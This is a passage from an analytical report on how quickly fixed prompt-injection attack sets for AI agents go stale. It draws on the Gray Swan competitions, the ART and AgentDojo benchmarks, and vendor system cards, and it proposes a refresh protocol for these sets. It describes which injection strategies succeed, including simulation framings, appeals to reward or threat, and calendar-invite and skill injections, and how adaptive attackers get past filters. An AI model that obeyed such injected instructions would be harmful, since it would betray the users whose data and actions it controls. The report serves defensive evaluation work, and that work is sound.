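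Some attacks that succeeded once fail when rerun on the original model, which also makes the numbers harder to interpret. Suppose participants send 1,000 attacks that each work 10% of the time. About 100 succeed and enter the set, but only about 10 of those work when rerun the next day. The success rate drops even though the model hasn't changed, because the set includes lucky results along with good attacks. Dziemian and colleagues scored each attempt once because of the volume, and they acknowledge that several runs would be more reliable. Any loss of potency on later models should therefore be measured from the rerun rate on the original model, not from 100%.

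### The 2025 competition and the ART benchmark

Gray Swan had already run a larger competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and colleagues describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attack attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and succeeded over 62,000 times. They broke every model in every type of scenario. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored the competition.

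Besides hijacking agents, participants in this competition could talk to an agent directly and try to make it break its own rules, for instance by persuading a shopping assistant to sell a gun to a 14-year-old. Direct attacks had an average success rate of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside data. The paper's combined average is 12.7%, although 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. The paper calculates these averages by session, which presumably explains the difference.

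When a model joined may also have affected its results. OpenAI's o3 entered late, after participants had practiced for weeks, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate.

From the successful attacks, the researchers chose 4,700 for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). They tested it on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the competition. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, the rate approached 100% for most models. The attacks also worked on models they weren't written for. One template, with the harmful request swapped in, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

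The researchers kept the benchmark private so that developers couldn't train on it, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* promised regular updates from future competitions.

### ART scores in later system cards

Most of the published record after that comes from Anthropic, which reported ART results in the system cards for its new models. Gray Swan ran the tests, using a selection of attacks that had worked on several models, and measured the chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 100 attempts. Because the attempts come from a stored collection, the tests simulate an attacker who keeps trying but doesn't learn from failure.

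Anthropic published two charts for Claude Opus 4.5, one for indirect attacks alone and one that also included direct attacks and jailbreaks. The Decoder reported attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, and up to 92% for competing models. These figures probably come from the combined chart, because Anthropic later reported 16.5% for the same model after 100 indirect attacks. Plotting 63% and 16.5% as a trend would wrongly suggest that the model had become much more resistant to attack.

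The indirect attacks give a more consistent series:

| Model | Reasoning mode | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not stated | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 15.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | on | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | on | 9.6% |

The scores fell overall, but Opus 4.8 did worse than the model it replaced. With 19 scenarios, each one is worth about five percentage points, so the difference between 6.0% and 9.6% is less than one scenario. Gray Swan and Anthropic also corrected grading errors before the Opus 4.6 results, so scores from earlier cards may not match this series.

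Much of the gap between these much lower rates and the near-100% results of July 2025 comes from differences in the tests. The July results covered all 44 scenarios and both kinds of attack, while this series covers 19 scenarios and indirect attacks only. The series also covers only one developer's models. Still, Zou, who had led the work on ART, said in December 2025 that some recent models were making "incredible progress" on such benchmarks.

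In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic announced that it would replace ART as its main benchmark because its models had scored close to the maximum for several releases. By 24 July 2026, when Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5, it had stopped reporting ART. The attacks were then about 15 months old and no longer useful for comparing Claude models, though ART might still have distinguished between weaker models.

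Attackers still had options despite a near-perfect score on ART. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reported that an automated attacker designed to beat Claude succeeded in 79% of computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts, with reasoning on and no extra safeguards. ART contains no computer-use scenarios, so it couldn't have revealed this weakness even when it was new.

### Did the quarterly updates appear?

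In March 2026, Dziemian wrote that Gray Swan planned to update the Arena benchmark quarterly, with new competitions, new scenarios and the latest models. At least one update followed. Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 use a benchmark labelled "Q1 2026", with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the targets in the competition that produced it, so the same selection effect applies to them as to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic warns that their scores aren't directly comparable with those of models that weren't targeted.

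Anthropic gives these results for other models:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The new set therefore still showed clear differences between developers' models in July 2026. Its ASR was almost the same against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a new release doesn't automatically make a set of attacks less effective. But the set could already measure little further improvement in the best Claude models, since its ASR on a single attempt was 0.2% against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8.

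Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards. This difference would, if anything, make the competitors' models look better.

It is less clear whether the updates were quarterly. The July card still used the first-quarter set, although a second-quarter one would have been due by then. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists no further Arena results between 18 March and 17 August 2026, though the company may have released some elsewhere. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 calls the model Anthropic's most robust so far on the external benchmark. However, Anthropic ran its prompt injection tests with a classifier that could pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, so the result describes the whole system rather than one model.

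Anthropic and Gray Swan also began holding short competitions around new releases, first for Opus 4.8 and then for Sonnet 5. In the second, experts had one week to attack unnamed models in 11 new scenarios. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate was 14.29%. The organisers were still setting up the Opus 5 competition when the model's card came out, so the card had no results from live attacks by people.

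Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally robust in both the live competition and the tests with stored attacks, and GPT-5.5 was weaker. This is good evidence that a recent set of attacks can rank models correctly. But even fresh attacks cover only the situations their designers thought to include, and both methods missed a large difference between the two Claude models. In Anthropic's test of browser agents, where professional red-teamers attacked agents without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with reasoning on and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

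### Who gets to see the attacks

Each laboratory gets the attacks on its own models and the Arena attacks on open models, while the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI get the full data. The public gets the scenarios, the judging system and 95 attacks, all of which succeeded against Qwen3 VL and failed against every closed model.

The researchers reasonably withheld working attacks on products that people use, but the public sample is useless for testing leading models because it contains only attacks that don't work on them. An outsider who ran those 95 attacks on a closed model from the competition would get a score close to zero, however easily other attacks could hijack it. Outsiders can write their own attacks for the published scenarios, but the results won't be comparable with Gray Swan's.

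Keeping attacks from the laboratories also makes it harder for them to explain their results. When Opus 4.6 unexpectedly did worse on ART with its reasoning mode on, Anthropic couldn't examine the scenarios or the model's answers to find out why. It didn't see the same pattern in its other tests, so it couldn't tell whether it had found a weakness in the model or a quirk of the benchmark.

Withholding attacks does not fully protect the benchmark. One attack template in the Arena presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. With only small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If a laboratory trained its model on the examples aimed at that model, the model could learn to resist the same template in attacks the laboratory had never seen. Its benchmark score would then improve more than its general resistance to new attacks.

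In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition, by contrast, the organisers published all 208,095 different submissions. The 839 participants wrote emails meant to make a simulated email assistant call a tool without permission. Because the submissions include failed attacks, researchers can see how often each kind of attack worked, without the selection effect of a collection that contains only successful ones. The drawback is that any developer can train on the submissions.

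### Prizes and the people who win them

Competitions produce attacks cheaply if one counts only the prizes. The Arena offered $40,000, or about $4.60 per successful attack, and the 2025 competition offered $171,800, or about $2.80. These figures exclude the cost of running the models and the time spent by organisers and unsuccessful participants. The average Arena participant made about 585 attempts.

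The most useful attacks, those that beat the best models, are much harder to get. At the rates in the Arena, one success took about 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 against Opus 4.5. In the later competition with Sonnet 5, it took more than 500. If models keep improving, organisers will need more attempts, and probably larger prizes, to collect the same number of these attacks.

Public competitions depend on a small group of people. The 50 most active participants in the Arena accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successes. Five attack templates worked across several models and scenarios, and for four of them, a single person had contributed every example. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when participants discovered such templates.

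A model's ASR therefore partly reflects who entered and what they found. If ten of the best attackers skipped the next round, success rates could fall even if the models were no safer. A higher prize could attract better attackers and raise the rates even if the models were no less safe. Organisers could check for this by including an old, unchanged model in each round. If the new participants also did worse against that model, organisers could attribute more of the fall to the change in participants than to the newer models.

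## How long a fixed attack set stays informative

Most of the studies in the earlier sections report two scores and the time between them, which is enough to calculate a half-life with the formula, though none was designed to measure one. The table applies the formula to one result from each of the six cases. All half-lives in this section are this report's own calculations.

| Case | Frozen | Fresh | First → later score | Time between | Implied half-life | Main bias |
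|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam techniques, 2003–2007 | list of known techniques | each month's spam | 100% → 52% or 49% still in use (two studies) | 36 or 50 months | 38 or 49 months | assumes that spammers used every technique from the start |
| Drebin | detector trained on 2014 apps | apps from 2015 to 2018 | F1 of 0.85 → 0.41 | about 23 months | 22 months | first score comes from a different kind of test |
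| Antivirus products, 2010 | 20 products | malware from the following days | 96% → 43% detected | 8–15 days | 7–13 days | most of the loss may come on the first day |
| AgentDojo, CAISI test | attacks from 2024 | attacks written for one model | validity ratio of 1 (assumed) → 0.14 | 7 months | 2.4 months | nobody measured the first value |
| Meta SecAlign, retested | developers' static test | attacks adapted to the defence | 2% static, 96% adaptive | none | none | both scores describe one defence, not a change over time |
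| Arena attacks | 2,679 attacks | Gemini 3 Pro | 45% → 16% successful | 5.1–7.8 months | 3.4–5.2 months | set includes attacks chosen for beating the older model |

The half-lives range from a week to four years, largely because the rows measure different things. In the first three rows, the attacks changed while the defence stayed the same, whereas in the last row the model changed and the attacks did not. The AgentDojo and Meta SecAlign rows compare old attacks with new ones on a single system, so they show a gap between the two but not a rate of decay.

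The spam figure is probably too long for many techniques. A technique that appeared in 2004 and vanished in 2005 lasted less than two years, but the calculation treats it as in use since 2003. The antivirus figure may be too short, because detection could have dropped as soon as the updates stopped and then barely changed for weeks.

### Drebin's first two years

Drebin's F1 score in cross-validation was 0.85, and half of that is 0.425. The frozen detector first scored below this level in months 22–24, when Kan and colleagues measured 0.41. Taking the middle of that period as month 23, the calculation is:

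log₂(0.85 / 0.41) = 1.05 halvings

23 months / 1.05 = 22 months

The weak point is the starting score, which comes from shuffled apps. A fairer start is the 0.75 that Drebin scored in the first three months after training. From the middle of that period to month 23 is 21 months, and the score fell by 0.87 halvings, which gives a half-life of 24 months. So changing the start makes little difference here, but changing the end makes a large one:

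| Last period included | Score | Half-life, starting from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2016 | 0.41 | 24 months |
| January–March 2017 | 0.31 | 19 months |
| July–September 2018 | 0.55 | 94 months |
| October–December 2018 | 0.14 | 19 months |

The estimated half-life would have been nearly eight years using data through September 2018, but the same calculation would have given 19 months using data through December 2018.

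It is better to estimate the half-life from all 16 quarterly scores than from two. If decay is exponential, the logarithms of the scores lie on a straight line, and the slope of the best-fitting line gives the half-life. Drebin's half-life is 33 months over the whole four years, 50 months without the final quarter, and 26 months over the first two years. "About two years" therefore fairly describes the first fall but not the four years as a whole, because the score rose from early 2017 to the summer of 2018.

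Kan and colleagues saw a similar recovery in DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin. It also first fell below half its cross-validation score in months 22–24, dropped to 0.23 in the next quarter and climbed back to 0.52 in the summer of 2018. The two different methods fell and recovered together, so the cause was probably the apps, or the features that both detectors used.

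An exponential curve also has the wrong end point, because it falls towards zero. If 10% of apps are malicious, a detector that has learned nothing and flags every app still has an F1 of 0.18. Drebin's final F1 was lower, at 0.14.

### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

Dziemian and colleagues reran the same 2,679 attacks on two models. The success rate was 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, a fall of 1.5 halvings (log₂(45/16) = 1.49).

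Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and for general use on 17 June. Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November, 7.8 months after the experimental release and 5.1 months after the general one. The half-life is therefore 5.2 or 3.4 months, depending on which release counts as the start.

The selection effect widens this range. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 were in the set because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without them, that model's rate would have been between 37% and 44%, as estimated earlier. The same 344 attacks should also come out of the newer model's score, but the published figures don't include how many of them worked on it. If none did, its rate on the remaining 2,335 would rise to 18%. A drop from 37% to 18% is one halving, which over the longer interval gives a half-life of 7.8 months.

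Gemini 3 Pro could also have inherited some of its predecessor's weaknesses. If half of the 344 attacks worked on it and all of them still worked on the older model, the success rates on the remaining attacks would be 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 37% for the older model. The rate would then have halved 1.7 times, which gives a half-life of 2.9 months over the shorter interval. A half-life of about three to eight months covers all of these cases.

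This is the half-life of the set's potency, meaning its success rate. Measuring how much validity the set lost would have required testing adaptive attackers on both models. Suppose potency halves every five months. If the adaptive attackers' success rate also halves every five months, the set loses no validity. If their success rate halves every ten months, the validity ratio (the set's success rate divided by theirs) also halves every ten months, since 1/5 − 1/10 = 1/10.

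The timing hints at which is more likely. The competition included GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, so participants probably wrote many of the attacks too late for Google to train Gemini 3 Pro on them. If so, the newer model resisted them either because it was better at ignoring injections in general or because Google had trained it on older attacks of similar kinds. In the first case, much of the fall reflects a safer model. The second case is closer to that of spam filters, which learned the words spammers had already used.

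### Why CAISI's gap is not a decay rate

In CAISI's results from January 2025, seven months after AgentDojo appeared, the old attacks succeeded against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time and the new ones 81%. If the validity ratio had started at 1, it would have halved log₂(81/11) = 2.88 times in those seven months, giving a half-life of 7 / 2.88 = 2.4 months.

But nobody ran a comparable adaptive test in June 2024, so the starting ratio is unknown, and the answer depends on it:

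| Validity ratio when AgentDojo appeared | Implied half-life |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.4 months |
| 0.83 | 2.7 months |
| 0.42 | 4.3 months |
| 0.20 | 12.5 months |
| 0.14 | no decay |

A starting ratio of 1 is too high, at least for GPT-4o. Choosing the best of AgentDojo's four supplied templates for each case raised the attack success rate against that model from 47.7% to 57.55%. An attacker who wrote nothing new could therefore have lowered the ratio to 0.83 (47.7/57.55) on the first day, and original attacks would presumably have lowered it further.

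The 0.42 in the table is based on the assumption that adaptive attackers would also have succeeded 81% of the time on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the default attack hijacked in 33.9% of cases. CAISI's result fits every row equally well, including the last, in which the attacks were as weak when new as they were seven months later.

In a single month of 2026, *AutoDojo* ran AgentDojo's static attack on agents that used the same small model with different defences. With no defence, the adaptive attacker did no better than the old template, so the validity ratio was 1. The ratio was 0.38 with the DataFilter defence and 0 with PIGuard. If two years of ageing had caused these gaps, the same attacks would have a half-life of 17 months against DataFilter and zero against PIGuard, and would not decay against the undefended agent. The attacks were equally old in every test, so their age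 can't explain the differences.

The same ratio can also describe very different risks. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a leading open model, the static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time without any defence. PIGuard reduced that to zero but also cut the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive attack succeeded 8.2% of the time, which is higher than the static attack's rate on the undefended model but a tenth of the rate CAISI found on Claude. A low ratio on a model like this means that the attack set is a poor test, but an adaptive attacker of this strength would still fail most of the time.

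### Smooth curves and sudden steps

Few agent benchmarks offer series long enough to test for exponential decay, and those that do don't look smooth. The cleanest comparison comes from AgentDyn, in which Li and colleagues ran AgentDojo's default attack on their own tasks. The attack hijacked GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in 37.8% of cases and GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, in 5.0%, which implies that its success rate halved every 6.2 months. But the rate for GPT-5 mini, released in August 2025, was only 0.4%, and ending the series there gives a half-life of 2.3 months. GPT-5 mini is a smaller model rather than a direct predecessor of GPT-5.1, and 0.4% is about two successes in 560 cases. Even so, a curve fitted in August would have predicted a rate close to zero in November.

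Counting in model releases instead of months doesn't solve the problem. The potency of Gray Swan's stored attacks halved between 1.0 and 1.7 times from one Gemini model to the next. In Anthropic's results on a later set, the attack success rate was 20.8% on GPT-5.5 and 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a tenth of a halving. Potency sometimes rises: Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat worse than Opus 4.7 on the older ART benchmark, though by less than one scenario, and AgentDojo's reported attack success rate on Grok models went from 5% or less to 33%.

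A fixed attack stays about equally effective against a given model until the developer changes something. Its effectiveness therefore changes in uneven steps, some of which are increases. A half-life fitted to these steps can still be useful as an average over many releases, but it doesn't predict much about the effect of the next one.

The half-life also depends on how many attempts the tester counts. Suppose an attack's chance of success on a single try falls from 5% to 2.5% in 12 months, giving it a half-life of 12 months. An attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 99% chance of at least one success at the start and a 92% chance a year later. The half-life calculated from those rates is about nine years. Two laboratories could therefore report very different rates of decay from the same data, and the one that allowed more tries would find slower decay as long as success was common.

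### Months of drift, minutes of evasion

Drebin's score fell by half in about two years through ordinary change in apps. In *AutoDojo*, a PIGuard filter stopped every static attack, but the paper's attacker reached a 26% success rate against it in two attempts. Ten more attempts added less than five percentage points. Drift can be measured in months, but evasion is better measured in attempts, and a program can make many of them in an afternoon.

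The two processes affect different parts of the formula. If the validity ratio follows the usual curve,

V(t) = V(0) × 2^(−t/h)

then targeted evasion mainly determines V(0), the share of the real weakness that a set reveals on the day it comes out. Drift and developers' training mainly determine *h*. A team that runs one adaptive test on one date learns a single value of V and can't separate the two. It takes adaptive tests on at least two dates, with attackers of similar strength, and none of the studies in the table did this.

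McFadden and colleagues' experiment with Android malware detectors is the best evidence that drift and evasion are separate problems. Monthly updates helped against drift but hardly against evasion, and adversarial training did the reverse. Likewise, even a new benchmark could have a validity ratio near zero.

Evasion can turn into drift. Someone finds a trick that works on one defence, others copy or sell it, and a few months later it is part of the ordinary traffic everyone receives. Image spam began this way, as a response to filters that read text.

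The idea behind an attack may last much longer than its wording. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 strategies. Two of the three most successful were forms of social engineering that researchers had discussed long before: telling the agent to stop thinking critically, and offering it rewards or threatening it with punishment. Each still worked in about 4% of attempts. In Fawcett's spam archive, mortgage offers similarly continued all year while individual campaigns came and went. A half-life measured on stored texts therefore probably underestimates how long the strategies behind them last.

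### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

Spam and malware researchers collected attacks that criminals had used. Agent benchmarks mostly contain attacks written by researchers and prize-competition entrants, and until 2026 there was little evidence about how real attackers were targeting agents.

Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It searched for well-known phrases, used a Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google found no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers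 had published in 2025.

The WildList testers were behind the criminals, with samples up to five months old. The situation with agents is almost the reverse, because researchers published working attacks in 2025 that hardly anyone seemed to be using on the web in early 2026. An attack set that misses most of what a skilled attacker could do may still be harder than anything Maria's agent currently meets on an ordinary web page.

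That could change quickly. The number of malicious injections in Google's scans rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate held, the number would double every seven and a half months. But this estimate is based on a short period, and Google didn't publish the underlying counts. The scans also left out most social media and all private email, which is where Maria's attacker would write. And because they looked for known phrases, they would miss injections with new wording, just as a frozen detector would.

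Other companies found similar signs of early activity. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which suggested that someone was using organised tools. Unit 42 (2026), the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported on a scam page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it.

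In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint described tools for sale on criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain injections. An invitation can appear in Maria's calendar before she accepts it, so an agent that summarises her week might read the hostile text even if she does nothing. A benchmark whose injections are all in emails would not measure how well an agent resists this attack.

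Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* calls the tools experimental and says that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers. It speculates that criminals have little reason to change their methods while tricking people works so well. Lowd and Meek made the same argument about spam, that a weakness can go unexploited for years if an easier method pays as much.

Some new attacks on agents wouldn't fit into a set of hostile texts. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports on four research teams that broke AI agents in ten days in July. One team found that any browser extension could fake a user's click and start built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including tasks that read the user's email. An agent could ignore every injection in a benchmark and still be vulnerable to this attack.

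### Attackers who use AI

The spam and antivirus numbers come from a period when people changed attacks mostly by hand. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had become markedly more common since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using software built for security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

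These are attacks by agents on ordinary computer systems, not injections aimed at agents, so they provide no success rates for a benchmark. But they are relevant to what any half-life estimate assumes about how much an attempt costs and how quickly an attacker learns from it. The NCSC says the tools search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and run cheaply on a large scale, much like an adaptive attacker. If criminals use similar tools against AI agents, adaptive attackers, which now appear mainly in research papers, could become common, and the gap between static and adaptive success rates would matter to many more users.

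The NCSC's findings also give a reason to keep old attacks. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and established good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The main change was speed, as the title of NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) suggests. If a system has become vulnerable to an old attack again without anyone noticing, attackers who can easily try everything will find the weakness sooner.

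Attackers' goals may change more slowly than their methods. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, the injected goals in a benchmark, such as stealing files or sending phishing emails, should stay relevant longer than the texts that deliver them.

The tools are also easy to detect for now, because they make many similar attempts. Someone who sends Maria's agent 25 versions of the same email in an hour gives a defender 25 chances to notice. Tests that allow unlimited attempts and never block the attacker can therefore exaggerate what an attacker would achieve against a monitored system.

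### Where the comparison with spam and malware fails

The history of spam and malware predicts the general pattern in agent security fairly well, though its numbers are harder to apply to agents. In all three fields, defences trained on known attacks do well on those attacks and much worse on new ones, product rankings can change when the attacks do, and retraining blocks particular tricks without fixing the weakness they exploit.

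How quickly spammers changed tactics depended on how much money they could make by doing so. A spammer who finds a gap in a popular filter can send ten million messages through it the same day. The reward for hijacking agents is still uncertain, since it depends on how many people let agents handle money and private files without checking. Prompt injection may therefore evolve more slowly than spam did for a while and then speed up once the first profitable schemes appear, which no half-life from the past could predict.

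Spammers and people who attack agents also get different feedback. A spammer could open an account with a large email provider and see which messages arrived. Maria's attacker learns less from her agent but can practise on a rented copy of the same model. Spammers could not easily do this with the personal word filters of the early 2000s, because each user's filter had learned from different mail. Millions of people use the same model as Maria, so an attack that works on it could work on many of them.

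That concentration affects defenders too. Dozens of antivirus companies updated their products on their own schedules, by 2007 often every few hours, so a stored attack's average success rate across all of them could decline fairly smoothly. Only a handful of developers make the leading models. When one of them ships an update, millions of agents change at once, and a stored attack can lose most of its effectiveness against them overnight. Developers also share tests. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Anthropic and Google both replay a fixed set of attacks from Gray Swan's public competition. If developers train their models to resist the kinds of attack in a shared set, it could stop distinguishing between models for all of them at about the same time. Pooling their results would then not give independent measurements of the set's half-life.

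The comparison fits worst for defences that restrict what an agent may do. The spam filters, Drebin and the antivirus scanners worked by recognising spam or malware, and attackers beat them by making it look different. Rewording an injection doesn't help much against Progent or CaMeL. In *AutoDojo*, the validity ratio for Progent was 1, so a set of attacks from 2024 still gave an accurate result two years later. Against CaMeL, both rates were zero, so the ratio is undefined.

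For defences like CaMeL, the tasks in a benchmark go out of date, rather than the attacks. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, where agents have to change their plans as they work. Even new attacks would not have revealed this.

The attacks could also go out of date if attackers turn to goals that the restrictions permit. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the injection makes it post a one-star review instead. A rule that simply allows the assistant to post reviews would not block this. Maria's agent needs permission to compare prices and write in her calendar, and those permissions are enough for an attack in which a bogus removal firm persuades it to misread a rival's quote.

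## How often to refresh a test set, and how

The maintainers of a benchmark can turn a half-life into a replacement date. Suppose they will use a set of attacks only while it keeps at least a share *v* of its starting validity. If validity halves every *h* months, it reaches that limit after *T* months, when 2^(−T/h) = v. Solving for *T* gives the refresh interval:

T = h × log₂(1/v)

| Half-life of validity | Interval if v = 0.9 | Interval if v = 0.8 | Interval if v = 0.5 |
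|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.5 months | 1.0 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | 0.9 months | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| 8 months | 1.2 months | 2.6 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 3.6 months | 7.7 months | 24 months |

A test set loses a fifth of its validity in about a third of its half-life, so the intervals between refreshes are short even when the half-life is long.

The table's three- and eight-month values are the ends of the range for the Arena attacks, and its 24-month value is roughly Drebin's half-life over its first two years. The formula needs the half-life of a benchmark's validity, but the Arena range describes the potency of attacks and the Drebin figure describes the score of a frozen detector. Nobody has measured the half-life of validity for an agent benchmark, so for now the table is more useful for comparing assumptions than for setting a refresh date.

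### If the half-life is wrong

The refresh interval is proportional to the half-life, so uncertainty in the half-life carries over to the interval. With *v* = 0.8, a half-life of three to eight months gives an interval of 1.0 to 2.6 months. The half-lives that fit CAISI's experiment range from 2.4 months to no decay at all, so the test set might need refreshing after three weeks or might never need it.

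If the maintainers plan with the wrong half-life, the share of validity left at the refresh is

share left = v^(assumed h / true h)

Suppose a team wants its test set to keep at least 80% of its starting validity, assumes a half-life of six months, and so refreshes the set after 1.9 months. If the true half-life is three months, validity has already dropped to 64% by then. If it is twelve months, validity is still 89%, and the team has refreshed the set earlier than necessary. A cautious team would therefore plan around the low end of its half-life estimate.

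A test set also decays while its maintainers prepare it. If they take two months to collect attacks, remove duplicates and check the scoring, a set with a six-month half-life is already down to 79% on the day they release it.

The formula also ignores how good the set was to begin with. A set with a starting validity ratio of 0.14 would still pass at 0.11, although it misses nearly everything. It is safer to fix a minimum for the ratio itself:

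T = h × log₂(V(0) / V(min))

With a starting ratio of 0.83, a minimum of 0.5 and a six-month half-life, the refresh interval is 4.4 months. With a starting ratio of 0.14, the interval is negative, which means the set was never good enough to use.

### Events that should prompt a check

Scores on agent benchmarks move in steps, so a fixed schedule, which suits gradual decay, is not enough. Maintainers should also check the test set when a new model comes out, when a new class of attack appears and when scores approach zero.

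In 2026 Anthropic published system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, then published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November. The gaps were 24, 39 and 69 days. If a test set were refreshed every 7.7 months, all four releases could have been tested against the same attacks.

After a model release, the maintainers can run an adaptive attacker on the new model with a sample of the benchmark's tasks and compare the result with the static score on the same sample. If the validity ratio is still acceptable, they can keep the set instead of rewriting it completely. If they ran an equally strong attacker on earlier models, they can also calculate the missing half-life of validity.

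New classes of attack can make a test set incomplete even if its existing attacks work as well as before. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, PayPal and other services. Injections in tool descriptions or in "skills" (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of job) succeeded more often than injections in the content the agent read. AgentDojo puts its injections only in the data that tools return, so her agent's AgentDojo score wouldn't measure the risk Maria took if she installed a house-moving skill written by a stranger.

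A score of zero is a reason to look for harder attacks. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (2026), no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario was a single independent try, a model with a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still get that result one time in twenty. PromptArmor reports a rate of 10.0% ± 4.2 points for the same model on long office tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and attacks were different. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. But anyone who saw only the zero could easily have thought the problem was solved.

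PromptArmor's own test is already near its limit for the best models. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 2.4% (±2.2) and Gemini 4 Argon scores 4.3% (±2.9), too close to tell which is safer. It would be practical to refresh a test set when it can no longer separate the two or three best models.

### A refresh protocol

Each of these steps deals with a problem that testers of spam filters, antivirus products or agents have already had.

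1. Date every attack and every score. The record for an attack should give the day someone wrote it, the system it first beat and the day it became public. The record for a score should give the benchmark version, the exact model, the reasoning mode, the safeguards and the number of attempts. Fawcett couldn't measure drift in mail collections without reliable dates, and xAI's AgentDojo scores don't form a usable series because they lack a version number. Scores should also expire, as VB100 certificates did after 180 days.

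2. Keep old attacks as a regression test, with a separate score. An attack that nobody reports may still be spreading, as the Cascade virus was. Training can also open new gaps. *AutoPI* reports that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

3. Add an adaptive attacker with a stated budget. The 79% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 on computer-use tasks, mentioned earlier, was for 200 attempts without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that the rate was 17.8% with one attempt, and 57.1% with 200 attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Any of these could pass for "the" ASR, so a score should come with the budget, the setting and what the attacker could see.

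4. Collect attacks against the strongest available system. In the Arena, such attacks also worked on weaker models, while the reverse was rarely true. They take far more attempts to find. The maintainers should name the target and report its score separately, because the selection counts against it.

5. Hold back a random private portion and publish it later. Because the split is random, the two portions should be about equally hard. If a new model does much better on the public one, its developer has probably trained on those attacks or close copies. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan published can't serve this purpose, because they weren't a random sample. On the first day, the maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of the private portion, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. Outsiders can then check it after the release.

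6. Renew tasks as well as attacks, since it was new tasks that exposed CaMeL's limits. Each version should add some tasks in which the agent has to change its plan or follow a legitimate instruction from outside.

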